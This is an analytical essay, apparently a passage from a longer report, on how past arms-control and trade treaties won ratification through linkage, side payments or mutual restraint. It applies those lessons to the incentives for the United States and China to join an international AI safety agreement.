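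The EU's concession also gave Russia only part of what it wanted. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* noted that Russia still needed agreements with China, Japan and the United States. Russia did not join the WTO until 2012, and by then it had refused a new Kyoto target. Linkage secured the ratification that brought Kyoto into force, but not deeper cuts in Russian emissions.

The EU used similar methods elsewhere. The article *The Kyoto Protocol* found that the EU offered most participants selective incentives, including the prospect of EU membership. The article also found no sign that domestic ratification constraints had affected the bargaining over the treaty, contrary to the prediction of Putnam's model, which fits the American case better.

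### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Because many ingredients of these weapons also have civilian uses, it requires chemical companies to declare certain activities and admit international inspectors. It also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside the convention, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

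This made American chemical companies more afraid of staying out of the convention than of joining it. Their trade association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify. The association was lobbying for the convention, and it also had other reasons to support it after helping to shape the inspection rules. Still, the industry that would face most of the inspections was now asking senators to approve the convention.

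The threat was believable because enough other countries had ratified the convention by late 1996 for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. When the Senate voted on 24 April, its choice was to approve joining or leave American companies facing the convention's trade limits. In Putnam's terms, those limits enlarged the American win-set by making refusal less attractive.

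The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, with 29 Republicans in favour. Trade was only one reason it passed. The United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so it gave up little military power. Bob Dole, the former Republican leader, endorsed the convention the day before the vote, after the Senate attached conditions that answered some of his earlier concerns. President Clinton had also agreed to reorganise the government's foreign policy agencies, as Jesse Helms, the convention's leading opponent, had long wanted. Helms allowed the treaty to reach the floor but voted against it.

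Two years after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, only four Republicans supported the test-ban treaty. Critics of both treaties argued that determined cheats could escape detection. But unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the test ban carried no risk of lost exports for American industry if the country stayed out. That probably does not explain all of the difference in support, because many senators thought nuclear weapons far more important to American security than chemical ones. Still, it suggests that a penalty for staying out can win domestic support without a new concession from any foreign government.

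### The Law of the Sea

Negotiators of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention put many subjects into one package. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal countries wanted control of fish and oil near their shores, and many developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. States could not join only the parts they liked, because the convention prohibits reservations except where it expressly allows them.

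The United States approved of most of the convention, including its rules on navigation, but objected to the part on seabed mining, which set up an international authority to license mining and gave it a mining enterprise of its own. Private companies would have had to share technology with the enterprise and accept limits on their production. Developing countries saw these terms as a fair return for minerals that belonged to everyone, but President Ronald Reagan's administration thought they set a bad precedent and refused to sign the convention.

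The mining provisions worked like the fishing rights in the table. They helped bring in many states, but they made the package unacceptable to the United States, which had some of the most advanced mining companies. The United States could also decline the package without losing what it valued most. In 1983 Reagan announced that the country would treat the navigation rules as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they join the convention. Other countries could hardly close the straits only to American ships, so they had little left to withhold.

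An agreement in 1994 removed most of what the United States had disliked. It dropped the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits, and promised the United States a seat on the authority's council if the country joined. Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that year. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and 2007, and the Navy and much of American industry supported the convention, but it still did not reach a floor vote. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, the minimum needed to block it.

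By then the objections had moved beyond the original dispute. Opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body and giving foreign judges and officials authority over American conduct, and they argued that the country already had the navigation rights it needed. Removing the disputed provisions improved the treaty for the United States but did not win over senators who had come to oppose the institution itself. A concession that attracts some members can therefore lose another member's support long after negotiators withdraw it.

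### Emigration and trade with the Soviet Union

In the early 1970s President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tried to link most major issues in US-Soviet relations. They hoped that trade and arms control would give Soviet leaders a reason to show restraint elsewhere, especially in conflicts in poorer countries. The two governments agreed on general principles of conduct in 1972, but the wording was vague and each side read it in its own favour. The Soviet Union could therefore support its allies in Africa and deny that it had broken any promise.

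A trade agreement signed the same year set out a more definite exchange, in which the United States would reduce its tariffs on Soviet goods to the rates it charged on goods from most other countries, and the Soviet Union would repay part of its wartime debt. Congress had to approve the tariff change, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted freer emigration in return. Their amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

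The pressure had some success at first. The Soviet government stopped collecting a heavy tax on educated emigrants in 1973, while Congress was considering the amendment. Jewish emigration had already risen from about 400 people in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973, an increase Kissinger attributed to private diplomacy. In late 1974 he arranged a compromise based on private Soviet assurances, but Jackson announced it as a victory. Soviet leaders might have quietly let more people leave, but publicly accepting American supervision of their emigration policy was a much larger concession.

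In January 1975, days after the amendment became law, the Soviet government repudiated the trade agreement. Another cause was that Congress had limited American credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, which made the agreement less valuable. Emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975, but it had begun to fall before the law passed, and it reached about 51,000 in 1979 without normal trade. Romania, which had less power to refuse, accepted the amendment's terms in 1975 and received lower tariffs.

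Congress kept the amendment in force against Russia for two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Russia had stopped restricting emigration. In 2012, after Russia joined the WTO, Congress passed a law that stopped applying the amendment to Russia but also imposed sanctions on Russian officials over human rights. A legislature may be reluctant to give up leverage it gained over one issue when the original dispute ends.

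### New opponents and wider quarrels

Adding a subject to a treaty also brings in the people who care about that subject. Suppose 20 senators oppose an AI treaty and 20 others oppose a tariff agreement with the same country. Each agreement would win 80 votes alone. If the government combines them and every senator votes against a package containing anything they oppose, the combined treaty wins only 60 votes and fails. Davis's example of exporters shows that the opposite can happen when the new subject brings in stronger supporters than opponents, although the new opponents count for more under a two-thirds rule.

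Disputes over one issue can also spread to another that negotiators have tried to keep separate. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have limited American and Soviet nuclear forces. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to make the talks depend on Soviet behaviour in Africa, but his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, did not. Carter tended towards Vance's view but warned that Soviet actions could make the treaty harder to ratify. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he asked the Senate to postpone considering SALT II, and it never voted on the treaty. The treaty was already in trouble, but the invasion ended any realistic chance of approval.

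Governments can reduce this risk by signing separate agreements at the same time, each with its own withdrawal rules. Under this arrangement, the trade items that the United States and China agreed to alongside their AI dialogue in 2026 could survive if the dialogue ended. But either government could also stop cooperating on AI without losing the trade benefits, so those benefits would give it little reason to stay.

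## Arms treaties that rested on mutual restraint

The governments in the last two sections won support for treaties by offering money or trade, or by threatening exclusion. The argument's third premise is that an agreement always needs a concession beyond restraint when it would otherwise leave a party worse off. The best candidates for counterexamples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In all three, the parties mainly exchanged limits on weapons for other limits on weapons, and the US Senate approved each by a wide margin.

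### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new warships. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) reports that the British Admiralty found it could neither afford to continue the race nor stop while the others went on. A government in that position gains from a limit on everyone, so it needs no separate concession to accept one.

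In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. He also proposed scrapping those under construction and fixing the American, British and Japanese totals at a ratio of 10:10:6. 1914-1918-online describes the proposal as an anchor for the rest of the talks. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the proposal would have left the powers with about half the tonnage that the US Navy's advisory board had suggested, and the board protested in vain.

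The final treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), bound five countries to these long-term limits in tons.

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan's naval experts had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%, but this was not clearly a loss. Suppose that without a treaty the United States would have built 20 capital ships and Japan could have afforded 8, or 40% as many. A treaty that allowed them 10 and 6 would leave Japan with fewer ships but a better ratio, and save both countries money. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led Japan's delegation, saw that mutual cuts could work in Japan's favour, according to the National WWII Museum's *The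 Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. But he could not be sure how many ships Congress would pay for, and Japan's government and parliament had publicly supported 70%.

On 2 December 1921 Kato asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could justify 60% to the Japanese people, which was his immediate problem. Hughes's plan would also have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service. According to minutes quoted in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of a 1936 meeting of American officials, Kato said it would help him if the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications and naval bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would accept the same limit on Formosa (now Taiwan) and other islands. In Putnam's terms, Kato was asking Hughes to help enlarge Japan's win-set.

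The bases mattered because Hawaii is more than 3,000 nautical miles from Japan. If the United States had 10 battleships and Japan had 6, the United States might keep all 10 in action near Japan from a well-equipped base at Guam. If damaged ships had to return to Hawaii for repairs, it might keep only 7 there. Japan would then have 6 ships against 7, which is better for Japan than the 7 against 10 it would have under a 70% ratio with an American base at Guam.

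Kato had already raised a freeze with Balfour on 1 December. At a meeting that day, Hughes said Americans would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own territory. He suggested, as a personal idea, that either country could build fortifications, but that the other could then cancel the whole naval treaty. After Kato's appeal on 2 December, Hughes said the United States might consider a freeze if Japan also accepted the American naval plan and a political treaty on the Pacific.

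Article 19 of the naval treaty froze bases and fortifications in many of the three powers' Pacific islands. The freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong but not Hawaii, so Kato got only part of what he had asked for. It also left out Singapore, where Britain later built a large naval base. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, while both scrapped older ships.

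The State Department official Eugene Dooman searched the conference minutes in 1936 and concluded that the United States had accepted the freeze on fortifications "largely by way of concession to Japan", as Pell records. The United States may not have given up much. At the meeting where he reported this, a general called the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral said the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. But these officers were speaking after the freeze had been in force for more than a decade. Norman Davis, who chaired the meeting, thought the country had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability that Japan had not kept. British officials later had to defend accepting the freeze too. In January 1942, after Hong Kong had fallen to Japan, a member of Parliament asked about its defences, and the Prime Minister cited Article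 19 (Hansard 1942), which had lapsed five years earlier.

The Japanese officials who approved the package considered it as a whole. The American ambassador, Charles Warren, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister, Uchida Kosai, was willing to yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement on the Pacific. The government had taken the question away from the naval experts. Uchida told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, that Japan should not decide the question on a narrow basis and must not become isolated. The council was satisfied, and nobody there discussed whether Japan needed a 70% ratio.

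The freeze on bases was mutual restraint, but it also fits the definition of issue linkage because it covered a second subject and made up for an unequal limit on the first. The Washington treaty therefore gives the third premise some support in Japan's case. For the United States and Britain, which had equal limits, the savings and the other parties' restraint were probably enough.

Countries outside the treaty could do little to exploit it because Germany had been disarmed after its defeat and Russia was recovering from civil war. The treaty also limited the spread of warships by forbidding members to build oversized ones for other countries or transfer their own to foreign navies.

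The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required members to tell one another when they began and finished a replacement ship and what its dimensions were, but it provided for no inspections. Battleships take years to build in large shipyards, so building one in secret was hardly possible. A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside, and Japan later built several cruisers well above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

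The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1 on 29 March 1922, without reservations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Notes on International Affairs From March 5 to April 5*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that the treaty may have been received favourably because the American delegation included a senator. It included two, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders. Lodge had helped to defeat the Treaty of Versailles, so by including him Hughes gave one of the Senate's most dangerous critics a stake in the result.

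The Senate was much less willing to approve the political treaty that Hughes had attached to the bargain. The treaty committed the United States, Britain, France and Japan to respect one another's rights to their Pacific islands, and it ended the alliance between Britain and Japan. The Spectator (1922) reported that the Senate approved it by 67 votes to 27, only four more than it needed, and added a reservation that it created no alliance or commitment to use force. The wider bargain had made the ratio easier for Tokyo to accept, but the political treaty added a risk in Washington, where the limits on ships were popular.

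France was the last to ratify the Washington Naval Treaty, partly because it resented having the same limit as Italy. It had accepted a low limit on battleships on condition that the ratio did not apply to smaller ships and submarines. The French Senate approved the treaty 287 to 3 in July 1923, according to Time, and it took effect the following month.

The freedom France wanted, to build any number of cruisers, became the treaty's main weakness. The treaty limited only each cruiser's size, to 10,000 tons, and its guns, to 8 inches, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. Every navy then wanted the largest cruiser allowed, and *Treaty Cruiser* describes the limit as both the maximum and the minimum for new designs. By 1930 the British Empire had begun 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan had begun 12. This race was smaller and cheaper than the battleship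 race, so the treaty still saved money, but the parties had to negotiate again over cruisers in 1927 and 1930.

In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan extended naval limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty allowed Japan about 70% as much tonnage as the United States in these ships overall, but only about 60% in the largest cruisers. Japan's naval staff objected strongly, and the government's decision to overrule them caused a political crisis. That November, a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year. Politicians who supported naval limits had much less influence after that.

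Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan said it wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit offensive warships. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal navies. By then, Japan's leaders saw the ratio, which Kato had accepted as part of a wider settlement, as a permanent mark of inferiority.

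If one country gave notice to end the treaty, it ended for everyone. In Barrett's model, members usually cannot make such a threat credible, because those that remain would do better to carry on. The rule did not keep Japan in. In March 1936, two months after Japan walked out of a conference in London, the United States, Britain and France still signed a weaker treaty, which limited the size of ships but not their number. It let them use larger guns if Japan refused the new limit on gun size, which Japan did.

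The Washington treaty's limits on capital ships held for more than 13 years. Apart from the two ships the treaty allowed Britain, the three largest navies began no new battleships until 1937.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. Early in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered two or three, but no number would have won domestic approval in both countries.

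The negotiators of the August 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left underground tests out of the ban instead of finding a concession that would win Soviet agreement to inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Soviet leadership, and the final talks took only 12 days. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that experts doubted whether the technology of the time could detect secret underground tests. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The National Archives explains that it allowed underground tests as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them.

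In the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the same kinds of nuclear tests, and neither compensated the other. Both had just finished large series of tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had wanted to combine the ban with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but he settled for a promise to discuss one. Each side could expect to detect an atmospheric test by the other because aircraft could collect radioactive debris far from the explosion.

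The concessions came inside the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the Soviet Union might gain an advantage while American weapons research slowed down. They told the Senate that they could support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards:

- an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists
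- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and monitoring foreign nuclear programmes

President John F. Kennedy accepted these conditions and repeated the assurances in a letter that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, read to the Senate. He thus promised the laboratories and armed forces money and work in return for accepting the ban, an internal side payment like the one later made over New START.

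The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, with 55 Democrats and 25 Republicans in favour. It needed 66 votes, so 15 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that some nuclear weapons designers opposed it, most famously the physicist Edward Teller. Nobody can tell whether open opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have changed 15 senators' votes, but it might well have, since several who voted yes had pressed for the safeguards.

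The test ban is the clearest of the three counterexamples to the third premise as it applies between governments. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit in exchange for the other's and received little else of value. If domestic concessions also count, the treaty is a counterexample only if it would have passed without the safeguards. Either way, an American president could give the Senate what it wanted without asking Moscow for anything.

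The safeguards also made the treaty less useful as arms control. Kennedy had won support for banning some tests partly by promising to carry out many of the others. Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO, and the National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making such tests routine. The United States carried out more than 700 tests after 1963, about twice as many as before. The treaty did little to limit the nuclear competition because each side kept a good substitute for what it gave up. It did much more for public health, because the superpowers stopped releasing the large amounts of fallout that had frightened most of the public.

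France and China refused to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China would test one in October 1964. The ban would have hindered their weapons programs more than those of the superpowers, which already had the results of hundreds of tests and more experience of testing underground. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that they later observed the treaty's terms without signing it.

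The Limited Test Ban Treaty survived France and China's refusal to join because neither could catch up with the superpowers in a few years by testing above ground. Their tests added fallout, but far less than the superpowers had been producing. The treaty has no expiry date, and members can leave on three months' notice, though none has. It had 124 parties by its fiftieth anniversary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

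### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The United States had little left to give up by the time the Senate considered the text, because President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the negotiations on the convention, and the government had already destroyed its stockpile.

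Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the case for a ban on biological weapons to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 1974. In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he admitted that violations would be difficult to detect in relatively closed societies, especially if they involved only research and development. He thought this mattered less than usual because the weapons' military value was "dubious at best", since their effects were unpredictable and nobody had military experience with them. He also said the weapons were morally repugnant and that a ban could discourage secret competition in biology.

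Iklé argued that by staying out, the United States would lose the benefit of other countries being legally barred from producing weapons it had already given up. The agreement therefore left the United States no worse off, so there was no loss for a concession to offset. The convention is evidence against the original argument's second premise, that a narrow agreement must leave some party worse off, but it doesn't provide a test of the third.

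The Senate approved the convention by 90 votes to 0 on 16 December 1974, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*. The convention had waited more than two years because of a dispute over another treaty, not because senators disliked it. The committee had put it aside while that dispute continued over the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Nixon administration said the protocol did not cover tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam, and several senators disagreed.

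Iklé's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* asked President Gerald Ford to approve a compromise reached with key senators. Ford kept the legal interpretation but gave up the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with some exceptions. Once the senators had the additional American restraint they had held out for, the Senate approved both agreements on the same day. Half a century earlier, the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol and kept it from a vote, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Biological weapons had no comparable industry behind them in 1974, and Nixon had already closed the military programme whose staff might have fought for it.

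The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, after the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It had no provisions for verifying compliance, according to A.T. Still University. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there.

The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons. With the military's own laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not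 prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Iklé's reasoning about verification depended on Soviet leaders also thinking that biological weapons were of little use. They evidently thought otherwise, and some may have believed that the American renunciation was a trick. If the United States would have given up its biological weapons anyway, the Biological Weapons Convention did not make it weaker. But American officials could be falsely reassured by Soviet membership, and the other members did not get the restraint the Soviet Union had promised. Iklé had warned the Senate not to treat the convention's limited verifiability as a precedent for other arms agreements.

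The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and has more than 180 members. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and site visits, partly because it feared they would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. American officials also thought the visits would probably miss a determined cheat. The United States had ratified the ban easily when it had no inspectors, but was unwilling to accept the drawbacks of adding them.

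### When restraint was enough

These treaties suggest five conditions under which states might accept restraint without a further payment. None of the treaties met all five.

| Condition | Washington, 1922 | Test ban, 1963 | Biological weapons, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few states had the capability | Yes, five main navies | Yes, three members and France | No, many could have developed it |
| Terms were equal, or someone compensated for inequality | Unequal for Japan, with compensation | Equal | Equal |
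| Outsiders were far behind | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Others could see cheating | Mostly | Yes | No |
| The thing forgone had low value | No | Partly, since underground tests remained | Yes, in the American view |

Two treaties support three of the conditions: few capable states, weak outsiders and visible cheating. These conditions also fit Barrett's result that two patient states can sustain mutual restraint if both gain from it and each can see what the other does. The evidence for the other two conditions is thinner. The Washington treaty is the only evidence that compensation can make unequal limits acceptable, and it worked for little more than a decade. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only evidence that states will ratify a ban they cannot verify when they think the weapon is nearly useless. Because the Soviet Union cheated, the convention is evidence about how to win ratification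 but not about how to secure restraint.

Three treaties that passed also cannot show that the conditions guarantee success, and the 1927 naval conference at Geneva collapsed under broadly similar ones. The United States, Britain and Japan met there to limit cruisers. They were still the leading naval powers by a wide margin, and cruisers were nearly as hard to hide as battleships. But the United States wanted an equal limit with Britain and preferred large cruisers with 8-inch guns, while Britain said it needed about 70 cruisers, many of them smaller, to protect its long trade routes.

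In 1927 the American and British governments both claimed to want naval equality, but the Americans measured it in tons and the British by what each navy had to defend. In 1930 Britain lowered its requirement to 50 cruisers, and the two countries reached an agreement with Japan. In 1934 US Secretary of State Cordell Hull opposed Japan's demand for an equal navy with much the same argument the British had used in 1927. Rough equality is therefore a less useful condition than it looks, because the parties have to agree on what to measure.

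Mutual restraint was enough for the two treaties that limited an active arms race partly because both left another way to compete. The 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, so navies built cruisers, and the 1963 test ban prohibited atmospheric tests, so governments tested underground. These alternatives made the limits easier to accept. France insisted on its freedom to build smaller ships, and the US Joint Chiefs insisted on an underground testing programme. In 1999 the Senate rejected a comprehensive ban that would have prohibited underground tests as well.

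## Who gains and loses when a treaty binds only some frontier developers

The Washington Naval Treaty bound every navy that could have exploited the others' restraint. An AI treaty without China would leave out a country that could exploit it, but if China joined, the United States might lose its lead. The argument's second premise is that a narrow AI safety agreement always makes at least one of the parties that must consent to it worse off. Testing this premise requires estimating what each party would get without an agreement, which depends on its chance of winning the race to build far more capable AI and on the chance that the race ends in disaster.

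### A model of the decision to join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to other countries how their owner had used them. An appendix models whether two rival powers would join and keep an agreement that relied on such chips. Each power either observes the agreement or races, and if one races, so does the other. The choice depends on four quantities:

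- U(C) is the value to a state of cooperation, in which both sides keep to the limits and the balance of power stays roughly as it is. The model sets it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, a state values winning half as much again as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or the loss of control over AI.
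- P(W) is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0, so a state that races gains only if it wins and no catastrophe happens.

```
Value of racing = U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W)
```

A state should join if this comes to less than 1. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie use guesses of 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom). They think U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for one that only wanted to keep what it had. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because a race without international coordination is presumably more dangerous.

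If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower has 20%, the leader gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, and the follower gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The follower should join the treaty, but the leader does slightly better by refusing.

| Risk of catastrophe | Leader's value from racing | Follower's value from racing | Who joins an equal agreement worth 1 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
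| 0% | 1.20 | 0.30 | Follower only |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Follower only |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 0.25 | Follower; the leader is indifferent |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | Both |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.15 | Both |

Aarne and Petrie say that, given plausible values, joining may still make sense for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. It does if the leader puts the risk above one in six, but with the values in their illustration, the leader would stay out. The answer is just as sensitive to the value of winning, U(W). If U(W) is 1.2, the leader should join even if it sees no risk, but if U(W) is 2, it should join only if it puts the risk above 37.5%.

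When the leader would refuse, the follower can offer it concessions. At a 10% risk, the leader needs at least 0.08 more than an equal agreement gives it. The follower gains 0.73 by joining, so it could give up any amount between the two and leave both better off. This assumes that the leader gains as much from a concession as the follower loses. If U(W) were 3, the leader would need another 1.16, but the follower could offer at most 0.46.

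With these numbers, the second premise holds for the leading country only when it thinks the risk is low. Side payments usually go to the poorer or weaker party, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, but here the country that is behind may have to pay the leader.

### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie admit that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than catastrophe, because a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the value of racing at a 10% risk would rise from 1.08 to 1.13 for the leader and from 0.27 to 0.49 for the follower, so both would have less reason to join the treaty.

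They also point out that a state almost certain to win could spend part of its lead on safety. In the model, if U(W) is 1.5, a state that estimates the risk at more than a third never races, however far ahead it is. In practice, a state far ahead could stay out of the agreement, slow down a little and still win. This third option, slowing down alone, reduces what a leader would concede to get a treaty.

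Both sides also share the same estimates in the model, whereas real governments tend to be optimistic about their own chances. Suppose both put the risk at 5%, but the leader thinks its chance is 80% and the follower thinks its own is 50%. The leader would need a concession of at least 0.14, and the follower would offer at most 0.29. If the follower agreed that its chance was only 20%, it would offer up to 0.71.

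The model has only two players, so no third state can free-ride. Suppose a country outside the agreement has a 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe even if the leader and follower cooperate. Cooperation is then worth 0.8 to each member, and the leader should join only if it thinks the chance that racing causes the catastrophe is above one in three, rather than one in six.

The model also leaves out the need to win 67 Senate votes. At a 30% risk, the leader gains 0.16 from joining, but that national gain may not persuade a senator whose state depends on data centres. A company may still oppose the treaty too, because its shareholders would collect a large part of the prize for winning, while everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe.

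### Three ways to draw the line

A treaty could bind only developers in the United States and allied countries, or American and Chinese developers, or every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

| Developers bound | Losers | Free-riders | Route of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and allied | American companies, and the US government if it loses its lead | Chinese developers | Customers, staff and investment move to unbound companies |
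| US and Chinese | The US government, if it thinks the risk is low; companies in both countries | Developers in third countries | Companies move training abroad; anyone can adapt models already released for download |
| All above a compute threshold | The largest developers, wherever they are | Developers just under the threshold, and states that do not join | Better methods produce dangerous models with less computing power |

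In the first design, China bears none of the burden and need not consent. American companies do, but a rule that slows OpenAI and Anthropic equally leaves their positions relative to each other about the same. They could gain from such a rule as long as Chinese companies did not overtake them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes this design as the second of three steps. He wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. His third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as well.

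The model fits the second design best. In the model, China, if it is the follower, would accept almost any terms, since racing is worth only 0.27 to it. But China's actual reaction to Amodei's proposal was hostile. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China catching up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

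Chinese officials may think China's chance of winning is much better than 20%, or that the race is not very dangerous. They may also have been responding to Amodei's whole package. He wants to combine pacing with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If China thought its chance was 50% and the risk 5%, it would value racing at 0.71. It would accept an equal agreement worth 1 but refuse one worth, say, 0.6 because it kept China permanently short of chips. An unequal limit also helped drive Japan out of the naval treaty.

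The third design looks the most even-handed because the rule names no country, but its burdens would still fall mainly on the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty limiting the scale of AI training, lists them: the end of the American lead, the loss of some beneficial uses of AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors. The paper argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse. In the model's terms, that is a claim that P(doom) is high, so an American senator who thinks it is low has no reason to accept the bargain.

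A compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. Aarne and Petrie warn that better algorithms could eventually make training runs below a fixed limit dangerous, and that it would not be feasible to control old chips without the security processor. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 100 units of computing power, the amount it now takes to build a dangerous model. If researchers halve that amount every year, a developer could legally build the same model with 50 units after one year and 25 after two. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would create new losers who had no part in the original bargain.

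### How long partial coverage could hold

If only American and allied developers slow down, the agreement lasts until its members fear that China will overtake them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts China about six or seven months behind.

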